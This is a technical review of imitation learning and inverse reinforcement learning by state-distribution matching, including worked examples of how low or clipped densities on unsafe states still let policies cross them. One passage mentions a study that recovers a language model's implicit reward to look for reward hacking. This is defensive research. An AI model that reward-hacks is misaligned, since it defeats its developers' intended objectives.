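They trained experts with SAC on four simulated robots, recorded 4, 16 or 32 trajectories and kept only every 20th step. Each method had three training runs. On the four-legged Ant, the average returns were:

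| Demonstrations | Cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82 ± 124 | 6,024 ± 155 | 6,607 ± 139 |
| 16 | 258 ± 292 | 5,811 ± 208 | 6,267 ± 312 |
| 32 | 147 ± 59 | 5,984 ± 58 | 6,365 ± 128 |

As on HalfCheetah, both versions of AIRL far outperformed cloning, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say the evidence is conclusive that state matching is the main cause. They do not rank AIRL and FAIRL, either of which could outperform the other with enough tuning.

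"Conclusive" seems too strong. If FAIRL does not reliably reduce the forward KL, its success is weaker evidence about the direction of the KL than they assume. The cloning baseline also looks weak in some tests. On the Walker robot, its return fell from 1,804 with 4 demonstrations to 726 with 32, although more data should have helped.

Better evidence comes from another method in the same experiment, DAgger, which runs the learner and asks the expert for the right action in every state the learner reaches. It keeps cloning's forward KL over actions, yet it scored 6,978 on Ant. This supports the view that the KL's direction is not the main problem. But DAgger has no explicit state-matching objective, so its success also fits the rival explanation, that practice in the environment accounts for much of the gain. (DAgger also had far more help, with 8,000 expert labels in each of 200 rounds.)

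### Knowing when to stop

Ghasemipour and colleagues kept the checkpoint from each run that earned the highest true return in test episodes. This is possible in a benchmark, but not for someone who uses imitation because no reward is available. Lee and colleagues also had to choose a checkpoint for GAIL. It was less stable than the exploration methods, so they used its best checkpoint by state entropy instead of its last one.

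Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, consider this a main weakness of adversarial imitation. The discriminator changes throughout training, so neither its output nor the policy's loss is a reliable measure of progress. Their alternative compares the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and so keeps some of the order that a state marginal discards. It uses three density models:

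- the expert's transitions, μ_E(s′|s), which the method learns once from the recordings
- the environment's response to an action, p(s′|s, a)
- the action that probably led from one state to the next, π′(a|s, s′)

By Bayes' rule, the policy's own transition probability is p(s′|s, a) π(a|s) / π′(a|s, s′). Substituting this into the KL divergence between the agent's and the expert's state sequences gives a reward,

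r(s, a) = E[log μ_E(s′|s) + log π′(a|s, s′) − log p(s′|s, a)]

plus a bonus for random actions, which SAC already includes. Updating the models and updating the policy both reduce the same KL, so the two steps no longer work against each other. The method can also estimate the KL during training, and the user can keep the policy with the lowest value. Boborzi and colleagues report that their method's advantage is clearest when the true reward is unavailable for choosing a policy. The estimate is only as good as the three density models, though, and those can overfit when there are few demonstrations. They reduced this by adding noise to the expert's states during training.

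### Matching without new interaction

All of the methods above run new policies in the environment during training, which is a problem in a real environment where bad policies can do damage. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents SMODICE, a method that matches states using only recorded data. It takes a small set of expert states without actions and a large set of other recordings that include actions but are of unknown quality.

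Write d_π, d_E and d_O for the discounted distributions of the policy, the expert and the other recordings. The aim is to minimise the reverse KL between d_π and d_E over states, but no samples from d_π are available. Ma and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead:

KL(d_π(s) || d_E(s)) ≤ E_{d_π}[log(d_O(s)/d_E(s))] + KL(d_π(s, a) || d_O(s, a))

Minimising the first term on the right is the same as maximising the reward log(d_E(s)/d_O(s)), which stays fixed because it does not depend on the policy. The last term keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, including the recorded actions, so if the recordings are poor, the policy that minimises the bound may not best match the expert.

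Training has three stages. First, a discriminator learns the reward. A value function then learns from the recorded transitions by minimising a convex objective, and its solution gives each recorded state-action pair a weight equal to how often the optimal policy would visit that pair relative to how often it occurs in the data. Finally, the policy clones the recorded actions using those weights. Training never returns to an earlier stage, so the oscillation of the two-player game cannot arise. The theory assumes that every state the expert visits also occurs in the other recordings.

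Ma and colleagues tested SMODICE on six simulated tasks, with one expert trajectory each and three training runs. It was the only method with stable, good performance on all six. On the four standard locomotion tasks, it came close to the expert and equalled DemoDICE, a similar method that also receives the expert's actions. But for these four tasks, the other recordings contained up to 200 expert trajectories, including their actions, among about a million random steps. SMODICE therefore had to find the good behaviour in the data without having to work out unrecorded actions.

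Other tests used experts with different bodies, such as a HalfCheetah with a torso half as long, and SMODICE was the only method to make any progress on that task. In another set, the expert data consisted only of examples of success, such as a microwave in its final position. No policy can realise this target, because it describes an expert who teleports straight to the goal. SMODICE still did best on all four tasks of this kind and was the only method to solve the microwave task. The closest match within the recorded behaviour was evidently good enough to complete it.

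### Matching with diffusion scores

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, keep the interaction with the environment but replace the discriminator. Their method, SMILING, borrows from diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. These models learn the score, the gradient of the log density, which points towards more probable data. SMILING adds noise to states and compares the scores of the expert's and the agent's distributions at many noise levels.

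It first trains a network g_E to predict the noise in noisy expert states. Each round then trains a second network, g_k, in the same way on the states of all earlier policies, and updates the policy by reinforcement learning to minimise the cost

c(s) = E[‖g_E(noisy s) − noise‖² − ‖g_k(noisy s) − noise‖²]

The cost is high where g_E predicts the noise worse than g_k does, which tends to happen in states that the agent visits often and the expert rarely visits. Both networks learn by plain regression, which is usually more stable than training a discriminator. But the overall problem is still a zero-sum game, as Wu and colleagues say. The structure is also close to that of Lee and colleagues' algorithm, and both methods keep a buffer of states from all past policies.

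SMILING's main baseline was a GAIL-style method with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network size, so the comparison isolates the effect of the objective fairly well. Each method had five training runs on each of six simulated tasks, four of them with a humanoid, using the states from five expert episodes of 1,000 steps. SMILING matched the expert on five tasks. On the sixth, getting a humanoid to sit, no method reached expert level, though SMILING improved fastest. On a running task, the GAIL-style baseline learned faster at first but began to oscillate strongly after two million steps, and SMILING had overtaken it by three million. Another baseline, which puts a diffusion model inside a discriminator, broke down numerically on all four humanoid tasks, so a diffusion model is not enough by itself to make training stable.

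Wu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the learned behaviour can be than the expert's. When the expert's or the learner's total cost varies little between episodes, the part of the bound due to limited expert data shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of expert samples. Earlier bounds for comparable methods shrink only with 1/√N. The new bound limits the average cost of a policy drawn at random from all training rounds, so a few of the stored policies could still enter an unsafe region in every episode.

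## Turning a target distribution into a reusable reward

Methods such as GAIL and f-MAX produce a policy but no reusable reward, because once the policy matches its target perfectly, their training signal is the same in every state. f-IRL (Ni et al.) instead learns a stationary reward, a neural network r_θ(s) with parameters θ that assigns each state a number.

Engineers can reuse such a reward, even for a robot with a different body, and they can inspect it. *IR³* (2026) presents a method for recovering a reward that explains a trained language model's behaviour, so that developers can look for reward hacking, meaning high scores for unintended behaviour. To check the recovered reward, the study trained a new model on it. This model's win rate was 48.1%, well above the starting model's 18.2% and only slightly below the 49.6% achieved by direct preference optimisation, a method that copies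 the behaviour without an explicit reward.

### The gradient

f-IRL uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy maximises its total reward plus α times the randomness of its actions. The number α is called the temperature, and the best policy for this objective is the soft-optimal policy. f-IRL gives a trajectory τ the probability

ρ_θ(τ) = p(τ) exp(r_θ(τ)/α) / Z

Here r_θ(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, p(τ) is the part of its probability that comes from the environment, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is exact only if the starting state is fixed and the environment responds deterministically to each action. Otherwise it also makes lucky starting states and transitions more likely, which no policy can do.

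Let η_τ(s) be the number of steps that τ spends in state s. The state marginal is then ρ_θ(s) = E_τ[η_τ(s)]/T. To see how it responds to the reward, write G(τ) = Σ_t ∇_θ r_θ(s_t) for the change in a trajectory's total reward when θ changes slightly. Because the probabilities must still sum to 1, a trajectory becomes more likely only if its reward rises by more than the average:

∇_θ ρ_θ(τ) = ρ_θ(τ) (G(τ) − E[G]) / α

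Multiplying by η_τ(s)/T and adding over trajectories turns this into a covariance:

∇_θ ρ_θ(s) = cov_τ(η_τ(s), G(τ)) / (αT)

The last step is the chain rule. Each state contributes ρ_θ(s) f(u) to the f-divergence, with u = p*(s)/ρ_θ(s), and the derivative of this term with respect to ρ_θ(s) is

h_f(u) = f(u) − u f′(u)

Adding h_f over states, weighted by visits, is the same as adding it over the steps of a trajectory. This gives the main theorem of Ni and colleagues:

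∇_θ D_f(p* || ρ_θ) = (1/(αT)) cov_τ( Σ_t h_f(p*(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇_θ r_θ(s_t) )

The covariance needs only trajectories from the current policy and an estimate of the density ratio, so the method never has to differentiate through the environment. For the three usual divergences, h_f is

- −u for forward KL
- 1 − log u for reverse KL
- log 2 − log(1 + u) for Jensen-Shannon

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so −h_f shows which way the reward tends to move. A constant does not affect a covariance, and the table shifts each column so that a correctly visited state has the value 0:

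| Agent's density relative to the target's | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| one tenth | 9.00 | 2.30 | 1.70 |
| equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 times | −0.99 | −4.61 | −0.68 |

All three raise the reward for an under-visited state and lower it for an over-visited one, which FAIRL's reward does not always do. Forward KL responds strongly to missed states but hardly distinguishes between visiting a state ten times too often and a hundred times too often. *Learning Rewards via State Marginal Matching*, an earlier version of the f-IRL paper, recommends reverse KL for safety-critical uses and forward KL for uniform exploration.

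The update adds up the mismatches along each trajectory and raises the reward of states that occur in trajectories with an above-average sum. A hallway that the robot already visits at the right rate can therefore gain reward because it leads to a room that the robot visits too rarely.

### What the fixed reward contains

The cleaning robot picks one room per episode and stays there. Its target is to spend 60% of its time in the living room, 30% in the kitchen and 10% in the corridor. If all rooms start with equal rewards, the robot picks each a third of the time. The forward-KL update then changes each room's reward in proportion to its target share minus its current share, which is +0.27 for the living room, −0.03 for the kitchen and −0.23 for the corridor. Training stops when the shares match the target. The living room's reward per step then exceeds the kitchen's by (α/T) log 2, and the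 kitchen's exceeds the corridor's by (α/T) log 3.

With these rewards, the soft-optimal policy is a random mixture with exactly the target proportions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, no fixed reward can make such a mixture the only optimal policy. Doubling the temperature α changes the shares to about 47%, 33% and 19%, so anyone who reuses the reward also needs to know the original temperature.

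### The algorithm

f-IRL repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward with SAC and collect its trajectories.
2. Estimate the ratio p*(s)/ρ_θ(s) at the states in those trajectories.
3. Compute the covariance over the trajectories and update θ by gradient descent.

The second step depends on the form of the target. If the designer supplies a density, the method fits a density model to the agent's states and divides one density by the other. With reverse KL, an unnormalised density is enough here too. If the designer or an expert supplies example states, the method trains a discriminator D and uses D/(1 − D) as the ratio. The discriminator here only measures the mismatch, so it can be discarded after training without loss.

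Sikchi and colleagues note that standard theory guarantees that gradient descent converges to a stationary point if the objective is smooth enough. That point may not be the best possible match. The guarantee also relies on the policy being exactly soft-optimal in every round, which SAC achieves only approximately.

In high-dimensional tasks, an early policy may never reach states near the expert's. All of its trajectories then look about equally wrong, and the covariance gives little information about how to improve the policy. Ni and colleagues therefore compute the covariance over an even mixture of agent and expert trajectories, so that the update reflects the differences between the two groups. The result is no longer the true gradient of the divergence, but it is still zero when the agent's distribution matches the expert's exactly, because every ratio is then 1 and the mismatch sum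 is the same for all trajectories. This method needs complete expert trajectories, so it cannot be used with a target distribution drawn by hand.

### Experiments

The first test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and a hand-specified target density that was either one Gaussian around a goal or a mixture of two. Sikchi and colleagues report that GAIL, AIRL, f-MAX and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) converged unstably, while the forward-KL and Jensen-Shannon versions of f-IRL achieved lower forward and reverse KL divergences. They do not claim this for the reverse-KL version, even when measured by reverse KL. The baselines were at a disadvantage because they need samples, which they had to obtain from the density by importance weighting. On an easier task, a point moving in a square room, every method brought both divergences close to zero.

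Ni and colleagues ran their imitation benchmark on four simulated robots, with 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories and three training runs per setting. On Ant with one demonstration, forward-KL f-IRL reached 0.82 of the expert's return, f-MAX 0.60 and MaxEnt IRL 0.54. The MaxEnt IRL figure comes from an average return of 3,179 ± 2,721, so its runs must have varied greatly, and three runs are too few to establish much of a gap.

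AIRL scored close to zero in this benchmark, more because of the set-up than because of AIRL itself. Ghasemipour and colleagues had obtained about 6,000 with AIRL on Ant, using four demonstrations. *GRACE* (2025), a study of rewards that a language model writes as program code, reports 4,308 for AIRL with 200 demonstrations.

Ni and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the learned f-IRL reward to test whether it was useful without the policy trained alongside it. Averaged over the three divergences, the new policies reached between 0.82 and 1.02 of the expert's return on the four robots. Policies retrained on MaxEnt IRL's reward reached between 0.79 and 0.96, and AIRL's reward gave −0.03 on HalfCheetah, the only robot on which they tried it. The f-IRL reward is therefore enough to train a new policy to near-expert return, but so is the reward from the older MaxEnt IRL.

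Sikchi and colleagues also used a learned reward to help an agent explore. They placed the moving point in a room with a hard-to-reach goal and distracting rewards, where SAC did poorly on the task reward alone. They trained f-IRL on a uniform target to obtain a reward r_prior and added λ(γ r_prior(s′) − r_prior(s)) to the task reward. A term of this form can speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. The f-IRL prior led to good returns over a wider range of λ and α than priors from the GAIL and f-MAX discriminators.

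The hardest test changed the robot's body. Ni and colleagues learned a reward from a healthy Ant and used it to train an Ant with two of its four legs disabled. A policy for the healthy body is useless here, and the new robot has to find another gait. Ni and colleagues describe how it propped itself on the disabled legs and crawled forward with the other two. The returns were:

| What the disabled Ant received | Return |
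|---|---|
| The policy that GAIL had learned | −29.9 |
| f-IRL's reward | 141.1 |
| MaxEnt IRL's reward | 145.5 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

Ni and colleagues took the GAIL figure from Fu and colleagues' earlier experiment, so not every row comes from the same code. The best single run with f-IRL's reward reached 232.5. The test supports learning a reward instead of a policy, but it gives no reason to prefer f-IRL to MaxEnt IRL. An average below half of what the true reward achieves also leaves a lot of room for improvement.

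### Recovering the true reward up to a constant

Ni and colleagues argue that f-IRL recovers the expert's reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state. In episodes of fixed length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it does not change how policies rank. If the claim held, the learned reward would be as good as the true one for any new body, but the result on the disabled Ant does not support this.

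The theorem assumes that the match is exact and that the expert is soft-optimal at the learner's temperature. Either assumption may fail in practice. If the expert's temperature was twice the learner's, the recovered rewards in the room example are half the true ones, and adding a constant cannot correct this error of scale. A hand-drawn target has no true reward behind it, so the claim of recovering one does not apply.

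Whether a learned reward is reusable also depends on the environment. Suppose a robot must alternate between the hall and one of several rooms, and every episode has an even number of steps. Adding one point to the hall and subtracting one from each room changes no episode's total. All policies keep their ranking, so the two rewards cannot be distinguished with any amount of data on the robot's behaviour. Yet they differ by more than a constant, and in a building where the robot may stay in a room, the altered reward would keep it in the hall more than the original. Fu and colleagues exclude such cases through a condition called decomposability. It requires that any two states be linked by a chain of states in which each pair of neighbours can follow directly from some common state. The hall and the rooms fail this condition because no place leads directly to both the hall and a room.

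### The dispute over AIRL

Ni and colleagues disagree with Ghasemipour and colleagues about whether AIRL minimises a reverse KL, and the disagreement depends on how Fu and colleagues derived the method. The biased weights that Ni and colleagues object to are importance weights, which correct an average for samples from the wrong distribution. Ni and colleagues reject the reverse-KL reading because it is based on an objective slightly different from the original one.

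AIRL's discriminator gives the policy the reward f − log π(a|s), where f is the discriminator's learned function and −log π(a|s) is an entropy bonus. If f could represent any function and reached its optimum before each policy step, this reward would equal the log ratio of the expert's density to the agent's, and Ghasemipour and colleagues would be right about that step. In practice f has a restricted form and lags behind the policy, so the policy step is closer to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on a slowly changing reward.

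The f-IRL team itself has been inconsistent about whether AIRL minimizes reverse KL. In their review of earlier work, Sikchi and colleagues deny that it does, but when describing their baselines they say that AIRL shares its objective with the reverse-KL version of f-MAX. Gupta (2021), an f-IRL co-author, states in the thesis *Adaptive and Efficient Models for Intent Recognition* that AIRL "can be shown to minimize the reverse KL divergence". Choosing AIRL for the caution that people associate with reverse KL would be unwise.

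### f-IRL as a baseline

Two papers from 2025 reran f-IRL with one demonstration per robot and got very different results. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) trained every method until it converged, with three runs each. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, kept the original settings but gave all methods the same batch sizes and number of training steps, with five runs each. Both also tested ML-IRL, which adjusts the reward to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions. As shares of the expert's return, the scores were:

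| Robot | f-IRL, trained to convergence | f-IRL, standardised training | ML-IRL, trained to convergence | ML-IRL, standardised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The convergence runs reproduce the original figure for Ant almost exactly. In the standardised runs, f-IRL essentially failed, with a return of 980 on Ant. GAIL and AIRL also ended just below 1,000. The simulator gives a robot about that much reward for staying upright through 1,000 steps, so these methods may have learned only to stand. Both papers report using the demonstrations released with f-IRL, yet their HalfCheetah experts score 5,098 and 12,266, so at least the HalfCheetah comparison used different data. f-IRL probably works when trained long enough with suitable settings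 and is fragile otherwise. ML-IRL did better on all four robots in both papers, and its performance did not collapse when the settings changed.

Chen and colleagues also claim that the basic form of f-IRL, with forward KL and a reward on states alone, is equivalent to ML-IRL. The two gradients coincide for episodes of one step, but in longer episodes f-IRL's covariance also multiplies the mismatch at one step by the reward gradient at another. The likelihood gradient has no such terms. Suppose a robot takes the routes AB, AC and DC equally often, and the target comes from taking them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. f-IRL then raises A's reward 0.93 times as much as B's, and ML-IRL raises it 0.80 times as much. Both updates still stop at an exact match, so the two methods share a goal when the target is realisable.

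Chen and colleagues' method, PIRO, limits how far the reward can move in one update. In theory, this guarantees that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls, provided the policy is exactly optimal for each reward. The practical version replaces the theoretical limit with an adaptive one. It reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper and slightly exceeded the expert's return on the other three robots. In a transfer test with a simulated moon lander, a reward learned in still air produced policies that mostly landed safely in random wind.

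### Inspecting and correcting a fixed reward

f-IRL's reward is fixed, but it is still a neural network, and reading it is hard. The code that the language model writes in *GRACE* is easier to check. Policies trained on that code scored 5,707 or 6,085 on Ant, depending on the language model, compared with 6,239 for the true reward. Finding a reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

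Researchers still judge most recovered rewards by how well a policy performs when it uses them. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) does this on a maze and a simulated kitchen, where its rewards gave the best or nearly the best control in most settings. For two higher-dimensional tasks, it checks only whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from poor ones. This test is weaker because a reward can rank recorded trajectories correctly and still give high scores to states that appear in none of them.

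A policy in training looks for exactly such states. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward learned from walking demonstrations that might also score an odd stationary pose highly, so that the robot learns to hold the pose instead of walking. Their remedy leaves the learned network alone and subtracts a penalty around each bad state that a checking program has found:

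patched reward = r(s) − λS(s), cut off below at 0 and above at a maximum

The field S(s) is a sum of smooth bumps, capped at 1. The bumps sit in the network's compressed representation of states, so a patch also covers states with similar representations. Before accepting a patch, the system checks whether it lowers the reward of protected demonstration states, and rejects or narrows it if so. In the main experiments, a simple checking program flagged any highly rewarded state outside the range of values in the demonstrations. Malomgré and Simoens point out that such a state need not be unsafe. Other experiments added rules absent from the demonstrations, such as keeping a distance from walls.

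Malomgré and Simoens built their patches for another kind of learned reward and used reverse-KL f-IRL as a baseline, adding its reward to the environment's reward at a tuned weight. Subtracting a penalty from an f-IRL reward would be just as easy, but the soft-optimal policy would then no longer match the original target and could still visit the penalised states. By the trajectory formula, a penalty δ makes a trajectory less likely than one that avoids these states by a factor of exp(δ/α) for each step spent in them, so any finite penalty leaves some probability of visiting them. Malomgré and Simoens call their patches a soft correction and not a formal safety shield.

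## Marking unsafe regions: low density, zero density and density limits

Under a finite penalty on a learned reward, a soft-optimal policy always has some chance of visiting the penalised states. The founding papers on state matching suggest encoding safety in the target distribution instead. Lee and colleagues write that a roboticist might give dangerous states small values of p*(s), whatever the task. Ni and colleagues suggest that the designer could specify that the expert never visits certain unsafe states, which they think may be easier than adjusting a penalty in the reward. In the earlier version of that paper, Sikchi and colleagues ask for "zero density on unsafe states". They add that nobody could list every expert trajectory that obeys a safety rule.

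Giving an unsafe region a small density rather than zero density can lead to very different behaviour if the agent has to pass through that region to reach the states it should visit, even though the two instructions look nearly the same.

### What the founding papers tested

Neither version of the f-IRL paper includes an experiment with an unsafe region. The Gaussian targets gave very little density to places far from the goal, so those tests show that f-IRL can concentrate an agent's time around a goal. But no place on the way to the goal was dangerous, and both versions report divergences and task returns but no measure of safety.

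The closest thing to a test is Lee and colleagues' Fetch experiment, whose target gave low density to states in which the block had fallen off the table. They reported coverage, the search for hidden goals and the match to the uneven target, but did not report how often the block fell in either the main text or the appendix. High coverage does not show that the block rarely fell, because a block on the floor counts as another position and could even raise the score.

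The simulator also ended an episode as soon as the block fell, so a fall could last at most one step and would barely affect a measure based on the share of time spent in each state.

Early endings cause a second problem, which Lee and colleagues do not discuss. When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the score log p*(s) does not change the best policy. When a fall can end the episode early, the constant can change the best policy, because a lower one reduces the value of the remaining steps, possibly below zero, and makes ending early more attractive. A designer who leaves the target unnormalised therefore also sets, perhaps without noticing, how much the agent loses by dropping the block.

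The D'Claw target discouraged fast joint movements, which is sensible on real hardware, but the results do not include joint speeds. So the founding papers proposed using the target distribution for safety, but did not show that it works.

### An unsafe passage

An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, shows what can go wrong. An episode lasts 10 steps. The agent either spends all 10 in region A, or spends one step in an unsafe region U and the other nine in region B. There is no other way to reach B. The designer wants equal time in A and B and gives U a tiny density ε, so the target is 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and ε for U. (These add up to slightly more than 1, which makes no practical difference for a tiny ε.)

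Let x be the share of episodes in which the agent goes to B. Its time shares are then

ρ(A) = 1 − x, ρ(B) = 0.9x, ρ(U) = 0.1x

and the reverse KL divergence from the target is

(1 − x) log(2(1 − x)) + 0.9x log(1.8x) + 0.1x log(0.1x/ε)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best-matching policy:

log(x/(1 − x)) = log 2 − 0.9 log 1.8 − 0.1 log(0.1/ε)

The same calculation is possible for the other two divergences. The table shows the share of episodes in which the best-matching policy crosses U:

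| Density of U in the target | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 27% | 49% | 50% |
| 10⁻¹² | 8.6% | 49% | 50% |
| 2 × 10⁻³² | 0.1% | 49% | 50% |
| exactly 0 | 0% | 49% | 50% |

When the target gives U a density of one in a million, the reverse-KL policy spends 2.7% of its time there, 27,000 times as much as specified. It crosses U to reach B, because an agent that never crosses misses half of the target, and the pseudo-reward log p*(s) − log ρ_π(s) grows without limit in B as visits there become rarer. The penalty for being in U is finite for any positive ε and applies to only one step in ten, so the best policy sometimes crosses, however small ε is.

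Lowering ε also does little to discourage crossings. Making ε ten times smaller reduces the odds of crossing, x/(1 − x), by only about 21%. In general, if a crossing takes up a fraction c of the episode, the odds are proportional to ε^c, so brief crossings are the hardest to discourage. A single unsafe step may be enough for a robot to fall down the stairs, but if a crossing takes one step in an episode of 1,000, a density of 10⁻¹² still leaves the agent crossing in about 49.5% of episodes.

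The low density would work much better if B had a safe entrance. The agent could then match the rest of the target without entering U, and the best match would keep the agent's time in U to about ε. Problems arise when the target puts density on states that the agent can reach only through U, and a designer who writes the distribution by hand may not know that it does.

Forward KL averages over the target's states, so it includes almost no direct penalty for extra time in U, but it is infinite if the agent never reaches B. An agent minimising forward KL therefore has to cross U, even if the target gives U zero density. Sikchi and colleagues warn that forward KL may lead an agent into regions the expert does not visit, and the example supports their preference for reverse KL where safety matters.

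Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, so even an exact zero puts only a finite cost on U, and here that cost is small.

Only an exact zero combined with reverse KL rules out the crossing. Any positive x then makes the divergence infinite, so the agent stays in A, where missing B gives a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69. With any other combination in the table, the density of U sets a finite penalty for crossing, and the best policy crosses when matching the rest of the target reduces the divergence by more than that penalty.

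An exact zero also has a drawback, because it requires that some policy can avoid U with certainty. If a gust of wind occasionally pushes the robot into U under every policy, the reverse KL is infinite for all policies and cannot be used to compare their safety.

### How an exact zero gets lost

Computers cannot do much with log 0, which is minus infinity, so programmers usually put a small number in place of the zero or limit the size of the result. Either change turns the prohibition back into a price. In the example, with reverse KL, some possible replacements have these effects:

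| What the code uses for U | Episodes that cross U |
|---|---|
| a log density ratio of at least −10 | 28% |
| a density of 10⁻⁸ | 19% |
| a score 20 points below A and B | 16% |
| a density of 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.02% |

The first row corresponds to a setting that Ni and colleagues used for their baselines. They clipped the discriminator's logit, which estimates the log density ratio, to the range from −10 to 10. This is a reasonable way to keep training stable, but the reverse-KL version of f-MAX uses the logit as its reward, so the reward can't fall below −10 per step in any state. A density of exactly zero therefore has about the same effect as a density of one in a million.

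Lee and colleagues' Fetch target separated a block on the table from a fallen one by 20 points, a density ratio of about 485 million. In the example, a gap that large still allows roughly one crossing every six episodes. This is not an estimate of how often the block fell in Fetch, because Fetch is a different problem and the agent can probably cover the table without the block falling. The last row uses roughly the smallest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision.

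Ni and colleagues also clamp f-IRL's learned reward to the range from −10 to 10. At temperature 1, which they used for the simulated arm Reacher, a trajectory through U can still be 485 million times less likely than one that stays in A. The clamp would therefore permit a very low crossing rate, but not a rate of zero. f-IRL also learns the reward from density ratios, which need their own floor when the target density is zero.

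Example states cannot express the difference between low and zero density. If a designer draws 10,000 states from a target with ε = 10⁻⁶, there is a 99% chance that none of them lies in U, so the sample looks the same as one from a target with an exact zero. In a continuous space, most harmless states are also missing from the sample, so the discriminator cannot use a state's absence to identify it as dangerous.

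### Limits instead of prices

A designer who wants the agent to spend no more than a given amount of time in U can state that as a constraint. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this for every state separately. The agent maximises its expected total reward subject to

ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ_π(s) ≤ ρ_max(s) for every state s

An upper limit on a state's density can mark danger or a scarce resource, and a lower limit can require the agent to visit the state. Safety is the special case in which the agent's entire distribution must lie within the safe states, so ρ_max is zero for all other states.

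Their method gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier, a number that acts as a price on breaking it. For the upper limit in state s this is σ₊(s), and for the lower limit σ₋(s). Both start at zero, and the algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward r(s, a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s).
2. Run the policy and estimate its density in each state.
3. Change the upper multiplier to max(0, σ₊(s) + α(ρ_π(s) − ρ_max(s))), where α is a step size, and update the lower one in the corresponding way.

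The next round therefore penalises a state more if the agent visits it too often, and less if its density is below the limit. The loop stops when the density satisfies every limit and multipliers are positive only for limits that the policy exactly reaches. Qin and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the final reward then collects at least as much of the original reward as any other policy that respects the limits.

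The designer still has to choose the limits, but they have a direct meaning, such as a share of time, and the algorithm finds the penalty size that enforces them. With a hand-written target density, the designer would have to guess that one crossing per thousand episodes needs a density of 2 × 10⁻³².

### What the guarantee covers

In practice, reinforcement learning never trains a policy perfectly, so Qin and colleagues assume that each round's policy falls short of the best one by at most δ. They also assume that the objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount μ, and that the step size is at most μ. The multipliers then end up within a constant times √(δ/μ) of an optimal set, and the value of the dual problem, which is solved for the multipliers, within a constant times δ/μ² of its best value.

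The abstract's claim that the method guarantees the constraints are met is stronger than what this theorem proves. The theorem bounds the multipliers and the dual value, but not how far the final policy may exceed a limit. The analysis also has no term for errors in the estimated density. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does not enforce the limits during training and that they saw occasional violations in the first iterations. Training on a physical robot would therefore need some other protection.

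Strong convexity also matters because the total reward is linear in the density and so has no curvature. Qin and colleagues say that one can add a strongly convex term to the objective. The unsafe passage shows what can happen without such a term. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step in B and nothing in A, and the limit allows it to cross U in 1% of episodes. A crossing earns 9 points. If the penalty for U is below 9, the best policy always crosses, and if the penalty is above 9, it never does.

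With a step size of 1, a policy that always crosses raises the penalty for crossing by 0.99, and one that never crosses lowers it by 0.01. So in the long run, about one policy in a hundred crosses in every episode, and the others never cross. The average over all rounds meets the limit, but the last policy may be one that always crosses. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that an optimal policy may have to randomise between a few deterministic ones to satisfy a constraint exactly.

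### A cap on the unsafe passage

State matching provides the missing curvature through the entropy of the state distribution. Take reverse KL with ε = 10⁻⁶ again, and now add a cap of 0.001 on the agent's time share in U. Each crossing takes up a tenth of an episode, so the cap allows crossings in at most 1% of episodes. If the price of U is σ, the best-matching policy satisfies

log(x/(1 − x)) ≈ −0.99 − 0.1σ

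As σ rises, the crossing rate falls smoothly from 27% to 1% at σ ≈ 36. A penalty of that size has the same effect as lowering ε from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻²², but the designer does not have to find that value of ε.

At the start, U's time share exceeds the cap by only about 0.026, so with a step size of 1 the penalty would need well over a thousand updates to reach 36. A larger step size would take fewer updates but could overshoot. Until the penalty is high enough, the policies cross U far more often than the cap allows, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

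The best policy uses up the whole cap. The divergence keeps falling as x rises towards 27%, so the best permitted value is exactly 1%. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for limits on expected cost. If every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, then a policy whose expected cost is below the limit cannot be the best permitted one, because mixing in a small enough amount of an unrestricted best policy raises the reward and keeps the cost within the limit. A designer should expect the agent to use all of the unsafe time that a cap permits, and should not treat the cap as a safety margin.

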